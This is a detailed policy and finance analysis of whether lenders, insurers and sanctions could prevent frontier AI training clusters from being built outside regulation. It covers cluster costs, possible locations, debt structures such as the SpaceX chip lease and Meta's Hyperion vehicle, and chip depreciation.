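# Capital, insurance and sanctions as limits on frontier AI clusters outside regulation

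## What a frontier cluster costs and what "outside regulation" means

A frontier cluster is a set of AI chips, at one site or several tightly linked ones, large enough to train a state-of-the-art model. The newest clusters each cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about as much electricity as a large nuclear power plant produces. Even the richest technology companies can no longer easily pay for them. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports that five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) more than quadrupled their combined yearly capital spending between 2020 and 2025, from some $97 billion to over $400 billion. He cites a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' operating cash flow for the first time.

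Outside money fills the gap, as either debt or equity. Borrowers must repay debt with interest, however the project turns out, and lenders usually want collateral, an asset they may take if the borrower stops paying. Equity investors buy a share of the project and earn a return only if it makes money. In Van Nieuwerburgh's account, developers, infrastructure funds and private equity investors supply the equity, while banks, private credit funds and securitization vehicles supply the debt. Many of these firms, and the insurers that cover the finished site, answer to a financial regulator somewhere.

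That dependence matters for AI governance because governments mostly oversee AI training through large, visible companies, either model developers or the cloud providers that rent them chips. Someone who owned the chips and put them where nobody supervised their use would avoid this oversight. An ungoverned cluster is a frontier cluster whose operator is not effectively supervised by any state that regulates AI training. Its builder might still need a bank and an insurer, and both might refuse.

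### The reference cluster

One gigawatt is a fair size for a worked example because the research institute Epoch AI expects five data centers of at least that size, each with a different operator, to come online during 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The example will date quickly, as Ben Cottier finds in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

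Published estimates of the cost of building a gigawatt of data center capacity range from $30 billion to $80 billion. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a Bloomberg scenario of $30 billion for a site near Abilene, Texas, of which $17.1 billion is for chips and servers. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, estimated $60 billion to $80 billion. In October 2026 Huang put the cost at $50 billion, covering land, power, the building shell, computing equipment, networking, storage and cooling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*.

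Huang sells the most expensive item on that list, and his company's figures have run above outside estimates before. In autumn 2025, analysts at the broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia was quoting $50 billion to $60 billion. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), they attributed the gap to Nvidia having future, more expensive generations of chips in mind. Eastmoney's *海外研选* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Bernstein's range had moved to between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on whose chips are used. That range is also uncertain, since Bernstein had just cut its price for one rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, chiefly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage. At some 3,557 racks per gigawatt, that one revision lowers the total by about $5.6 billion.

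Part of the disagreement is about what a gigawatt measures. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion buys a site that draws one gigawatt in all, of which about 830 megawatts reach the computing equipment and the rest goes on cooling and other overheads. Bernstein counts in a similar way. Epoch AI, in a model of yearly data center costs, counts the gigawatt at the computing equipment itself. Scaled up to that second definition, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure becomes $49 billion and Bernstein's highest becomes $45 billion. Analysts at BofA reach $49 billion too, taking their price of $49 million per megawatt as published in CNA's *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028*. The remaining spread is small enough to work with. In billions of dollars:

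| | Bernstein, from Eastmoney (scaled) | Van Nieuwerburgh (scaled) | BofA, from CNA | Reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 26.0 | 33.6, with networking | 31.4 | 30 |
| Networking | 4.8 | included above | 4.8 | 5 |
| Land, building, cooling and other plant | 10.9 | 13.2 | 12.8, with power and other equipment | 11 |
| Power equipment | 3.7 | 2.4 | included above | 4 |
| Total | 45.4 | 49.2 | 49.0 | 50 |

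Every later calculation uses a reference cluster with one gigawatt of computing equipment. It costs $50 billion, of which $30 billion is chips and servers. At Bernstein's rack density, it would hold close to 300,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

The total is probably too high for a large American buyer. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* cites Epoch AI's estimates for real sites, including $12.9 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 at about 340 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. The total may be too low for a newcomer. BofA puts the data centers of neoclouds (companies such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips) at $57 billion per gigawatt, and a lone builder on an island looks more like a neocloud than like Microsoft. None of these estimates includes the cost of a hull or a rocket.

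A high cost estimate may overstate how much a builder depends on lenders. Anyone who could pay $50 billion without borrowing could also pay $38 billion, but a builder who would need banks at the higher figure might not need them at the lower one. That need is even less certain for a builder willing to trail the frontier, because the cost of any fixed capability falls over time.

Most of the money is due before the cluster does any work. Bernstein's analysts estimate that electricity for a gigawatt site costs about $1.3 billion a year, even at a rather high tariff of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI estimates the total annual cost, including running costs and the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment, at about $8.5 billion, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. Financiers therefore have the most power to stop a project at the start, and they regain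 that power each time the chips need replacing.

### Five places to put it

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main grounds international law gives a state for claiming authority over a data center. Under the territorial principle, a state may govern conduct on its own soil, or conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may govern its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The paper cautions that a claim of jurisdiction becomes control only if the state can enforce it, the company cooperates, or an agreement between states settles the matter. This caution applies to every case below. At least one state may lawfully govern almost any place on earth or above it, so a cluster can go ungoverned only where each state with a claim lacks the means, the knowledge or the wish to act on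 it.

A small offshore state is the most obvious place to build a cluster outside regulation. The host has full authority over the site but may have no engineers to inspect it, or may not want to lose the tenant. The operator's home state also keeps a claim to jurisdiction through nationality, and in practice this gives the United States a claim over many foreign sites. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, representing 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024, investment is used as a proxy for computing capacity, and more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator. A builder who wanted to avoid US jurisdiction would have to do without the companies that run about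 half of the data center capacity outside the United States.

The high seas have no host state. A ship there is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and some states register foreign ships for a fee and supervise them lightly. Within 200 nautical miles of shore, the coastal state governs fixed installations. In both zones, the owner's and operator's home states can still claim jurisdiction based on nationality, and any power or data cable gives leverage to the state where it lands.

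The boldest claims about escaping regulation concern data centers in orbit. In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), the lawyer Vishal Sharma calls orbital servers "Legal Ghost Ships", beyond the reach of any audit or subpoena, because no court can seize a satellite and no inspector can board one. He grants that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves a satellite under the "authorization and continuing supervision" of a state, which he takes to be the launching state. This concession weakens his argument more than he allows, because his own example, SpaceX's plan for a million computing satellites, begins with SpaceX applying for permission to an American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. A court that cannot seize a satellite can still act against the company's bank accounts, ground stations and next launch. Sharma's worry fits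 foreign governments better, since India or the European Union may have a claim over their citizens' data in orbit but no practical way to enforce it.

The government of a sanctioned state may closely supervise a cluster on its territory, or even own it, but the cluster still counts as ungoverned if that government does not regulate AI training. The states that impose the sanctions have no control inside the country. They do have authority over their own companies, their own goods and payments in their own currency, and most of the argument about finance in this case depends on how far that authority extends.

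A secret site in an ordinary state reverses the problem, because the host has the legal powers it needs but doesn't know it should use them. Hiding the building itself is nearly impossible at this scale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that utilities already meter each facility's power use and that infrared imaging from a distance can detect the heat of undeclared data centers. The building's purpose is much easier to hide, because power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for such detection. A plausible secret cluster is therefore a declared data center with a false account of its owner or its work. A lender might notice more than an inspector, because lenders ask who owns the borrower and who will pay for the computing.

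### The claim, and the law it needs

The idea that finance would stop an ungoverned cluster rests on three premises, which can fail separately:

1. Need. The builder needs outside money, or needs insurance cover.
2. Source. Money and cover on this scale come only from firms that answer to regulators.
3. Refusal. Those regulators have the legal power to make the firms refuse, and the will to use it.

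Finance can stop a project only if all of these conditions hold for it at once. A billionaire or a government that pays from its own funds doesn't need outside finance, and a builder with a willing bank in an uncooperative country has another source of it. Limits on finance might still make such projects slower, more expensive or smaller, which is useful to a regulator but well short of stopping them.

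Banks turn customers away on a government's behalf every day, but they do it when the law requires it. A sanctions list names people, companies and sometimes whole governments that anyone under the issuing state's authority must not deal with. Customer checks establish who a client is, who owns or controls the company and where the money came from. If a builder appears on no list and made his fortune lawfully, the bank has no duty to refuse him. It may still decline because the loan looks foolish or the publicity looks bad, but a competitor may decide differently.

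Three kinds of existing rule could supply such a duty. Sanctions on persons and states depend on who or where the builder is. Chip export controls depend on the goods and their destination. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Ansari points out that these controls include no way to check who uses a chip after its sale or to detect its diversion through a third country. Anti-money-laundering rules depend on the origin of the funds. None of the three depends on whether anyone supervises what the chips compute.

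Laws about AI do not yet close the gap. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. These duties apply to the model and give a bank no reason to refuse a loan for chips. The United States came closer to regulating the cluster. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting requirements on cloud companies that hosted very large clusters and made them verify the identity of foreign customers. Another order revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing. Ansari writes that the authorities in all three places depend on computing figures that companies report about themselves. Identity checks by cloud companies would also not cover a builder who does not rent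 computing power.

No sanctions programme appears to make unsupervised computing a ground for listing in its own right. This is less certain than a claim about what a particular text says, because it is harder to confirm that something doesn't exist. It could also change quickly, since an American president can create a new sanctions programme by executive order after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. For now, a government that wanted to list the owner of an ungoverned cluster would need another reason, such as the owner's ties to a listed state or to a cyberattack.

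If governments licensed large training runs, or limited them by treaty, lending to an unlicensed cluster could become an offence. Ansari surveys several such proposals, including an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy and a scheme for registering chips and capping their use, and finds that all are still concepts or in early negotiation. The most far-reaching proposal is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the default outcome of superhuman AI. The paper proposes that governments build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development everywhere, and keep them ready for use. One question it leaves open is what levers exist besides control of chips and the security of models. Finance is an obvious candidate, and the question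 of how strong it would be matters even to readers who don't share the forecast of extinction.

The claim therefore needs testing under both present law and a possible future licence or treaty. Under present law, banks don't have to refuse a builder who has clean money, has no partners on sanctions lists, and lawfully buys chips for a country where the US government allows them. The premise that banks will refuse already fails for this builder, unless they do so out of caution. Under a future licence or treaty, the premise might hold among the states that joined, and the outcome would depend on whether the builder needed their banks and insurers.

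## How frontier data centers are financed

The companies building AI data centers owe about $1 trillion. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, breaks this debt down by type in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* In billions of dollars:

| Type of debt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bonds issued by hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) | 520 |
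| Loans to individual data center projects | 250 |
| Private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) | 200 |
| Securities backed by infrastructure or other assets | 60 |
| Loans to neoclouds, secured on chips and other assets | 35 |
| Total | 1,065 |

The total is rough because Hepp calls the private credit figure his own estimate, and some loans may belong in more than one row. He leaves out about $675 billion of leases that hyperscalers have signed but that haven't started. Borrowing against chips is the smallest row, but it is growing fast. In November 2026, a single deal raised about $44 billion to buy chips for SpaceX.

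### Company cash and bonds

Through 2024 the hyperscalers paid for most of their construction with cash their businesses earned. Chicago Booth puts their bond sales at about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, $120 billion in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, predicted in *Financing the AI boom* that companies would have to turn from cash flow to debt and that private credit would play a rapidly growing part (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). By June the BIS was comparing the boom to earlier ones that had ended in recession, according to Fortune (2026).

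An ordinary corporate bond gives the lender a claim on the company as a whole, not on any particular building or chip. SpaceX raised $25 billion this way in June 2026, at rates from 5.35% to 6.65% (Davis Polk, *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*). Buyers study the company's income and usually have little say over where it builds, so a company that can sell such bonds could put a cluster almost anywhere without a lender approving the site. But such companies have headquarters, staff and customers in countries that regulate them, so a government that objected to the cluster could pressure the company directly.

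### Project finance for land, power and buildings

A builder with a weaker credit record can borrow against the project. In project finance, a separate company owns one site, and lenders rely on that site's income for repayment. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes $38 billion in loans for two sites that the developer Vantage is building in Texas and Wisconsin for OpenAI's Stargate venture. As a startup, OpenAI could not have borrowed the money, so Oracle signed a 15-year lease on both sites, and its rent will repay the banks. The interest rate is about 6.4%, almost two percentage points above the yield on comparable Oracle bonds.

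This loan needed over 30 banks to arrange it, while a project loan rarely needs more than a dozen. Anyone who tried to finance a secret cluster this way would have to deceive the compliance staff of every bank in the group with the same false story.

The buildings of a gigawatt site can be financed with debt separate from any debt for the chips. KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, gave a preliminary rating of BBB to $14 billion of notes for a 974-megawatt campus in Michigan. That is close to the $15 billion that the reference cluster needs for land, building, cooling and power equipment. Oracle rents the entire campus, and its parent company guarantees the rent. Power can also be financed with separate debt. VoltaGrid (2025), which installs gas generators beside data centers, raised $5 billion from a group that included JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup.

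Lenders to these projects worry most about the rent. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) explains that the tenant may be able to cancel the lease if the building is finished late, which would leave the loan without its source of repayment. Power is the most likely cause of delay, because a new site can wait years for a grid connection.

### Meta's Hyperion vehicle

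Even a company as rich as Meta has reasons to borrow indirectly. In October 2025 it roughly doubled its debt by selling $30 billion of bonds. To finance Hyperion, a giant data center in Louisiana, it used a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that borrows money, owns the assets and repays the debt from their income. Under the terms Mint reported, the fund manager Blue Owl invested about $3 billion for 80% of the SPV, and Meta kept 20% in return for the $1.3 billion it had already spent. The SPV then sold $27 billion of bonds due in 2049, of which the bond manager Pimco bought $18 billion. Lenders supplied about 86% of the money.

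Meta pays rent to the venture, which pays the bondholders and then passes what is left to Blue Owl as dividends. Meta can end the lease every four years, so that the lease doesn't count as a long-term liability in its accounts. In exchange, Meta guarantees the value of the site. If Meta leaves, Blue Owl will sell the data center and pay the bondholders first. If the sale brings in less than the bondholders are owed plus Blue Owl's investment and a modest profit, Meta pays the difference.

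The $27 billion in bonds pay 6.58%, versus 5.5% on Meta's own comparable debt, which adds about $290 million a year in interest. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet, though it still carries most of the risk. Any builder can copy the legal structure, but without a guarantee from a company like Meta, its bondholders would have to rely on a very large building with no other obvious tenant.

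### The SpaceX chip lease

Hyperion's debt runs for more than twenty years, but chips lose their value much sooner. The SpaceX deal of November 2026 therefore uses a five-year lease. A special-purpose vehicle called Saturn Funding Trust raises the money, an entity backed by the asset manager Apollo buys Nvidia's Rubin chips, and SpaceX rents them. Each quarter, SpaceX pays in advance one-twentieth of the financed cost of each batch of chips, plus fixed-rate interest on the remaining balance, according to its regulatory filing as reported in Jornal do Comércio's *SpaceX firma acordo de US$ 40 bi com Apollo para financiar equipamentos* (2026).

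Press reports put the deal at anywhere from $32 billion to $47 billion, mostly because they measure different things:

- SpaceX's October filing gave about $40 billion as the principal it expected to repay through rent, without interest.
- The trust planned to issue $40.2 billion of securities, according to the CNBC report relayed by UA.News' *Space company SpaceX raises $44 billion for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026).
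- Strong demand let the arrangers, Apollo and Goldman Sachs, enlarge the deal, and on 20 November they announced a final figure of about $44 billion, as CNA reports.
- The $32 billion covers only three classes of bonds, which TechRadar's *SpaceX secures $44 billion funding deal* lists at $25.17 billion, $4.4 billion and $2.56 billion.
- The Financial Times gave $43 billion for the whole package, in the version that El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas* carried.
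- The equipment itself costs about $47.3 billion, according to World Journal's *SpaceX發債320億美元買Nvidia晶片 銀行先設防*.

The three classes of bonds add up to about $12 billion less than the $44 billion total. A bank loan accounts for at least part of the difference, and junior notes may account for the rest. The split is unclear because Apollo and Goldman describe the whole $44 billion as notes. The price of the equipment exceeds the total debt by another $3.3 billion. Equity would normally cover that gap, but no equity investor is named in these reports.

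Lenders accepted SpaceX's Nvidia GPU deal because SpaceX can't easily stop paying. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* describes a "hell-or-high-water" lease, under which SpaceX owes the rent even if the chips break or become obsolete. At $44 billion and an interest rate of 8.26%, the first year's rent would be about $12 billion. SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to OKDIARIO's *Es oficial* (2026).

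Pledging $47 billion of chips appears to have added little to the lenders' confidence. The trust's notes due in 2031 pay about 7.7%, while SpaceX's unsecured bonds due in the same year yielded about 7.2% on the day of the sale. Investors demanded the higher rate even though the rating agency Moody's rates the chip notes one grade above SpaceX itself. Novelty explains some of the difference. *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026) cites an analyst at the research firm CreditSights who thought the arrangers had deliberately offered a generous rate to attract traditional investors.

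According to the Financial Times, the lenders tried to add a clause barring SpaceX from sending the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess and sell them. It is unclear whether the final contract contains that clause. SpaceX has said it will use these chips on Earth, and a Moody's report places them in American data centers that SpaceX controls.

### Loans secured on chips

Neoclouds borrow most directly against graphics processing units (GPUs). In a GPU-backed loan, the borrower usually pledges the GPUs together with the customer contract they will serve. CoreWeave, which pioneered the structure, places such loans in special-purpose vehicles (SPVs). In a delayed-draw loan, the lenders commit a total at the start, and the borrower can draw it in stages as the chips arrive. The customer's payments then repay the debt.

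The loans have grown quickly. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone, $7.5 billion in 2024, and $8.5 billion in March 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The company now has about $50 billion in total debt.

Banks have begun to make similar loans in Asia, where the few earlier ones came mostly from private credit funds. Chuang and Liu describe a $3.1 billion loan to Zankore, a data center operator in Indonesia. Citigroup advised on the debt, and Singapore's United Overseas Bank underwrote it with four other banks. Zankore is now seeking another $6 billion as it expands tenfold, to one gigawatt. A borrower far from the United States and Europe can evidently still get loans from international banks.

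Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that Zankore fails to sell, a guarantee that a builder avoiding regulation would find hard to get. In return, Zankore must charge its customers more than the rate Nvidia promised to pay and share revenue with Nvidia. Nvidia made a similar promise to GMI Cloud, another Asian borrower. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity, and in August 2026 it joined Apollo and other asset managers in a plan to mobilise as much as $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

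Other chip makers also guarantee debt used to buy their chips. In June 2026 Apollo and Blackstone created a vehicle to raise $35 billion for chips that the AI company Anthropic would lease. Broadcom, which makes the chips, promised to cover any shortfall if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than the debt. Chicago Booth notes that a collapse in demand for AI would damage Broadcom's own business just when lenders needed its guarantee.

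A guarantee from the chip maker could make up for the lack of a reliable customer. It would also give the US government more control over the project, because Nvidia and Broadcom are American companies that must obey export controls. A government that can stop them from shipping chips to a site can also stop them from guaranteeing the site's debts.

### When expensive credit becomes refused credit

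The annual cost of a loan follows from its size, its interest rate and its length. If P is the sum borrowed, r the yearly interest rate and n the number of years, then equal yearly payments of A will repay it:

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The reference cluster needs $30 billion of chips and servers. If the builder borrows all of that for five years, the costs in billions of dollars are:

| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Total interest over five years |
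|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 8.26%, the rate on SpaceX's largest class of notes | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| 16%, close to the yield on CoreWeave's distressed bonds | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| 40% | 14.7 | 43.7 |

Repaying the principal alone takes $6 billion a year, so the interest rate matters less than it would on a long mortgage. Going from the 7% a reputable borrower might pay to the 16% a distressed one might pay adds about $1.8 billion a year. The rate would have to reach roughly 40% to double the yearly payment due at 7%. An owner with a large income from elsewhere might accept the extra $1.8 billion a year to avoid supervision.

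A cluster that must repay its debt from its own revenue can absorb a much smaller rise in interest rates. Lenders to such a project look at the debt-service coverage ratio, which is the cash left after running costs divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. At a ratio of 1 the project can just make its payments, and lenders want a margin above that. Suppose the reference cluster earns $9 billion a year after running costs. At 7% interest the ratio is 1.23, which many lenders might accept. At 16% it is 0.98, too low to cover the payments. A lender who thinks the project is risky can't solve the problem by charging more, because a higher rate makes default more likely, so past some point lenders refuse to lend at all.

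By the same calculation, the owner would need to charge about $4.10 per chip-hour at 7% and about $5.00 at 16%, assuming a required ratio of 1.3, electricity at $1.3 billion a year and some 300,000 chips running around the clock. Those prices leave out staff, repairs and any debt on the building. Customers who could rent from a supervised competitor for less would need a reason to pay more.

A cluster used only to train its owner's model earns nothing from customers. Its coverage ratio is therefore zero at any interest rate, and a project lender will refuse the loan regardless of the owner's politics or the site's location. The owner can still borrow against other income, as SpaceX does, or find someone to guarantee the debt.

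CoreWeave's troubles in late 2026 show how much lenders care about who stands behind a loan. Investors were wary of CoreWeave as a company but willing to lend when Meta was the customer. In October its bonds fell to distressed levels, and some yielded 15% to 16%. The cost of insuring its debt against default rose to about 1,200 basis points, or $1.2 million a year for every $10 million insured. James Martin, a credit strategist at the Japanese bank SMBC, told Reuters that investors still had an appetite for data center projects far from completion: "There is still a price." By 1 December one of CoreWeave's bonds yielded 16.57%. Yet UA.News reports that CoreWeave was arranging a new $4.3 billion chip loan at the time, and that investors had offered far more than it was seeking. Meta's contract to use the chips backed the loan.

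A 16% yield on CoreWeave's existing bonds doesn't show that a new borrower could raise $30 billion at that rate. Somebody has to hold bonds that have already been issued, and a low enough price will attract a buyer, but a lender can decline to make a new loan. CoreWeave also has large commitments from Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. A builder with no customers would look riskier to lenders than CoreWeave did in its worst weeks.

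A guarantee may also help explain why two chip financings for Elon Musk's companies had such different rates. In late 2025, Apollo was offering investors debt at 10.5% to buy chips for his AI company xAI, with possible extra payments if the chips held their value. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* records that a vehicle run by the same sponsor borrowed $3.5 billion at 7.375% that month, with a SpaceX guarantee. The guarantee may not account for the whole three-point difference, because the debts may have differed in other ways. The loan covered only part of the $5.4 billion price of the chips, and equity investors supplied the other $1.9 billion. If lenders financed the same proportion of the reference cluster's chips, its builder would need about $10.5 billion of equity for the chips alone.

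### Lenders' conditions applied to an ungoverned cluster

An anchor contract is a long-term commitment by a creditworthy customer to pay for a cluster's capacity. Cleary Gottlieb treats it as the foundation of data center finance and says investors in projects with weaker tenants need a parent company's guarantee, a hyperscaler's backing, or a building they could lease to someone else. An ungoverned cluster would struggle to offer any of these. A customer or guarantor rich enough to satisfy lenders will usually have assets and business in regulated countries, so governments there could threaten it with penalties.

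Chinese technology companies could be an exception. Tencent, for example, was to be the end user of chips that GMI Cloud wanted to buy for a site in Thailand, according to Chuang and Liu. An American threat might worry Tencent less than it would worry Microsoft. But China's government supervises Tencent closely and could object to a cluster for its own reasons.

Lenders also want an enforceable lien, which is the right to seize and sell the collateral after a default. An ungoverned builder's prospects depend on the place:

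- In orbit the lien is nearly worthless, and SpaceX's lenders treated it that way.
- At sea, a creditor would need a court that could reach the vessel, and a floating cluster might never enter a port.
- In a sanctioned country, a Western creditor could have trouble removing the chips or even collecting the debt.
- A small offshore state could pass laws that favour creditors, though lenders would have to believe that its courts would enforce them against a tenant on whom the state depended.
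- A secret site in an ordinary state gives lenders a perfectly good lien, because the local courts work normally.

A strong promise to pay can partly replace a lien on the chips, because their resale value is too uncertain for lenders to rely on. Mike Arougheti, who runs the private credit firm Ares, said in September 2026 that nobody had been able to explain to him how quickly GPUs lose value. But SpaceX's lenders had an unusually strong promise to pay and still tried to keep the chips on Earth, so they evidently wanted the chips as collateral too.

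A credit rating is less essential. Many investors are allowed to buy only rated debt, and some accept ratings only from certain agencies. JPMorgan obtained a single rating for the Vantage loan, from Kroll (KBRA), so the banks could not sell it to a class of funds that controls about $1.3 trillion. The banks still made the loan. An ungoverned builder that could not get a rating would likewise lose many possible buyers for its debt, though not necessarily all, and would pay more to the rest.

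Lenders also expect the site to be insured, usually at the tenant's expense. If insurers refused cover, a lender might refuse the loan even if it had no objection to the borrower.

Sanctions and export controls are the laws that affect these loans most directly. An analyst at S&P Global Ratings told Chuang and Liu that banks lending against chips for Chinese customers will have to check that the ultimate users aren't violating any sanctions or restrictions. A bank can also write this into the contract as a promise by the borrower, so that the borrower defaults if the promise is false. Some ungoverned builders could truthfully make that promise today.

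The promise could soon also cover remote use of the chips. The United States is considering a law to limit Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips through computing rented in other countries. If it passed, lenders would have to ask who was using a data center remotely as well as who had bought the chips.

A licence for large training runs would be easier for lenders to handle, because they already ask for permits. New York's pause on environmental permits for the largest data centers took effect in July 2026, and Cleary Gottlieb warns investors that ignoring such rules could leave them with a useless site. Lenders would want to see a required training licence for the same reason, since a government that closed the site would also cut off the rent. They would have this incentive only where the government could close the site.

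### Whose money private credit lends

Private credit funds can lend in place of banks, and they face far lighter rules. Because they don't take deposits, they aren't subject to the rules that protect depositors, and regulators watch how much they lend, and to whom, less closely. But sanctions bind them as strictly as they bind banks, so neither a credit fund in New York nor JPMorgan can lend to a borrower on a sanctions list.

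Most of the money in these funds also comes from other investors. In Hepp's stress test, a severe fall in the value of AI debt would cause $60 billion to $140 billion of lasting losses. Private credit funds and similar vehicles would take the losses first and pass them on to their investors, which include pension plans, endowments and private-equity-owned insurers. Banks would usually lose less, because they hold debt that is repaid earlier.

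Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov of the BIS describe the same links in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). They call the debt of these separate vehicles "shadow borrowing" because it works like company debt but mostly stays off company balance sheets. Private credit funds and insurers provide much of the money, and banks support the vehicles with funding lines. A bank could therefore disrupt a vehicle's financing by withdrawing its line, even if it had not lent directly to the cluster.

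The SpaceX deal drew on the same sources. Funds managed by BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and KKR made early commitments, and Pimco committed $4 billion. An investment manager quoted by El Cronista expected insurers to be among the buyers.

Private credit is also too small to provide $30 billion unnoticed. Reuters cites an estimate of $49.8 billion for all direct lending, the main form of private credit, in the third quarter of 2026. The chips for one reference cluster would have taken about 60% of that total. In October, the asset manager Carlyle urged lenders to limit how much they put into AI computing before the boom went any further. A fund that followed this advice would finance only a small share of any one cluster, so the builder would have to persuade many funds.

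Regulated investors could still finance an unsupervised cluster. Insurance regulators check that insurers can pay their claims, and pension regulators do much the same for pensions, so neither has an obvious reason to object to a well-secured loan for such a cluster.

If Western governments forbade such loans, Chinese banks would be the clearest alternative. A loan banker at a European lender told Chuang and Liu that big Chinese technology companies are fairly safe customers for Asian data centers partly because they can bring Chinese banks into the deal.

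## Chip depreciation and the cost of replacing hardware

The longer chips last, the less often a builder must go back to lenders and suppliers. A chip's life can be defined in three ways. Its accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase price as an expense, a practice called depreciation. Its physical life ends when it fails. Its economic life ends when newer chips make it uncompetitive to run, even if it still works.

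A chip can stay useful for years after its accounting life ends. Nvidia's V100 came out almost ten years ago, and no large cloud company gives its servers an accounting life close to that long, but the chip still runs some mid-sized language models. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that its larger-memory version now sells at a markup of about $200.

### The lives that companies choose

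Managers choose how many years to depreciate a chip over, and the choice changes the company's reported profit but not its cash. In Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses if depreciated over four years and $5,000 a year over eight.

Microsoft lengthened the period over which it depreciates its servers and network equipment in 2022, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025), and other companies made similar changes. Amazon has since shortened the period for some of its equipment.

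| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for the rest | Cut from 6 for some in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 5 in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Adopted in 2023 |

Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last in the same month that Meta lengthened its own. The financial research company Hudson Labs finds in their filings that the change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's 2025 depreciation and cut Meta's by $2.92 billion. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) reports that Amazon attributed its change to the faster pace of technology development. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. Except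 for CoreWeave's, these estimates cover ordinary servers as well as AI servers, so they are weak evidence of how long AI chips last.

Buildings last much longer than chips and servers. In 2026 Microsoft raised the accounting life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. The owner of the reference cluster would therefore mainly need to replace the $30 billion of chips and servers.

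### Burry's charge and the replies

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that technology companies were depreciating their chips over too many years. Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years, and he thought the old ones would lose their value at a similar pace. He estimated that the largest companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", a quotation that opens Darden's business school case *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*.

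Nvidia disputed the claim in a detailed memo to Wall Street analysts and rejected any likeness to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, according to the newsletter The Dig. Burry replied that the memo rebutted things he had never said (Deep News, *"Big Short" Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo, Confirms Holding Put Options*, 2025). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a year later that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that his company would probably keep using its chips after fully writing them off, because computing was scarce and even an H100, a chip from 2022, was worth more than it had been a year earlier (Feeley, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, 2026).

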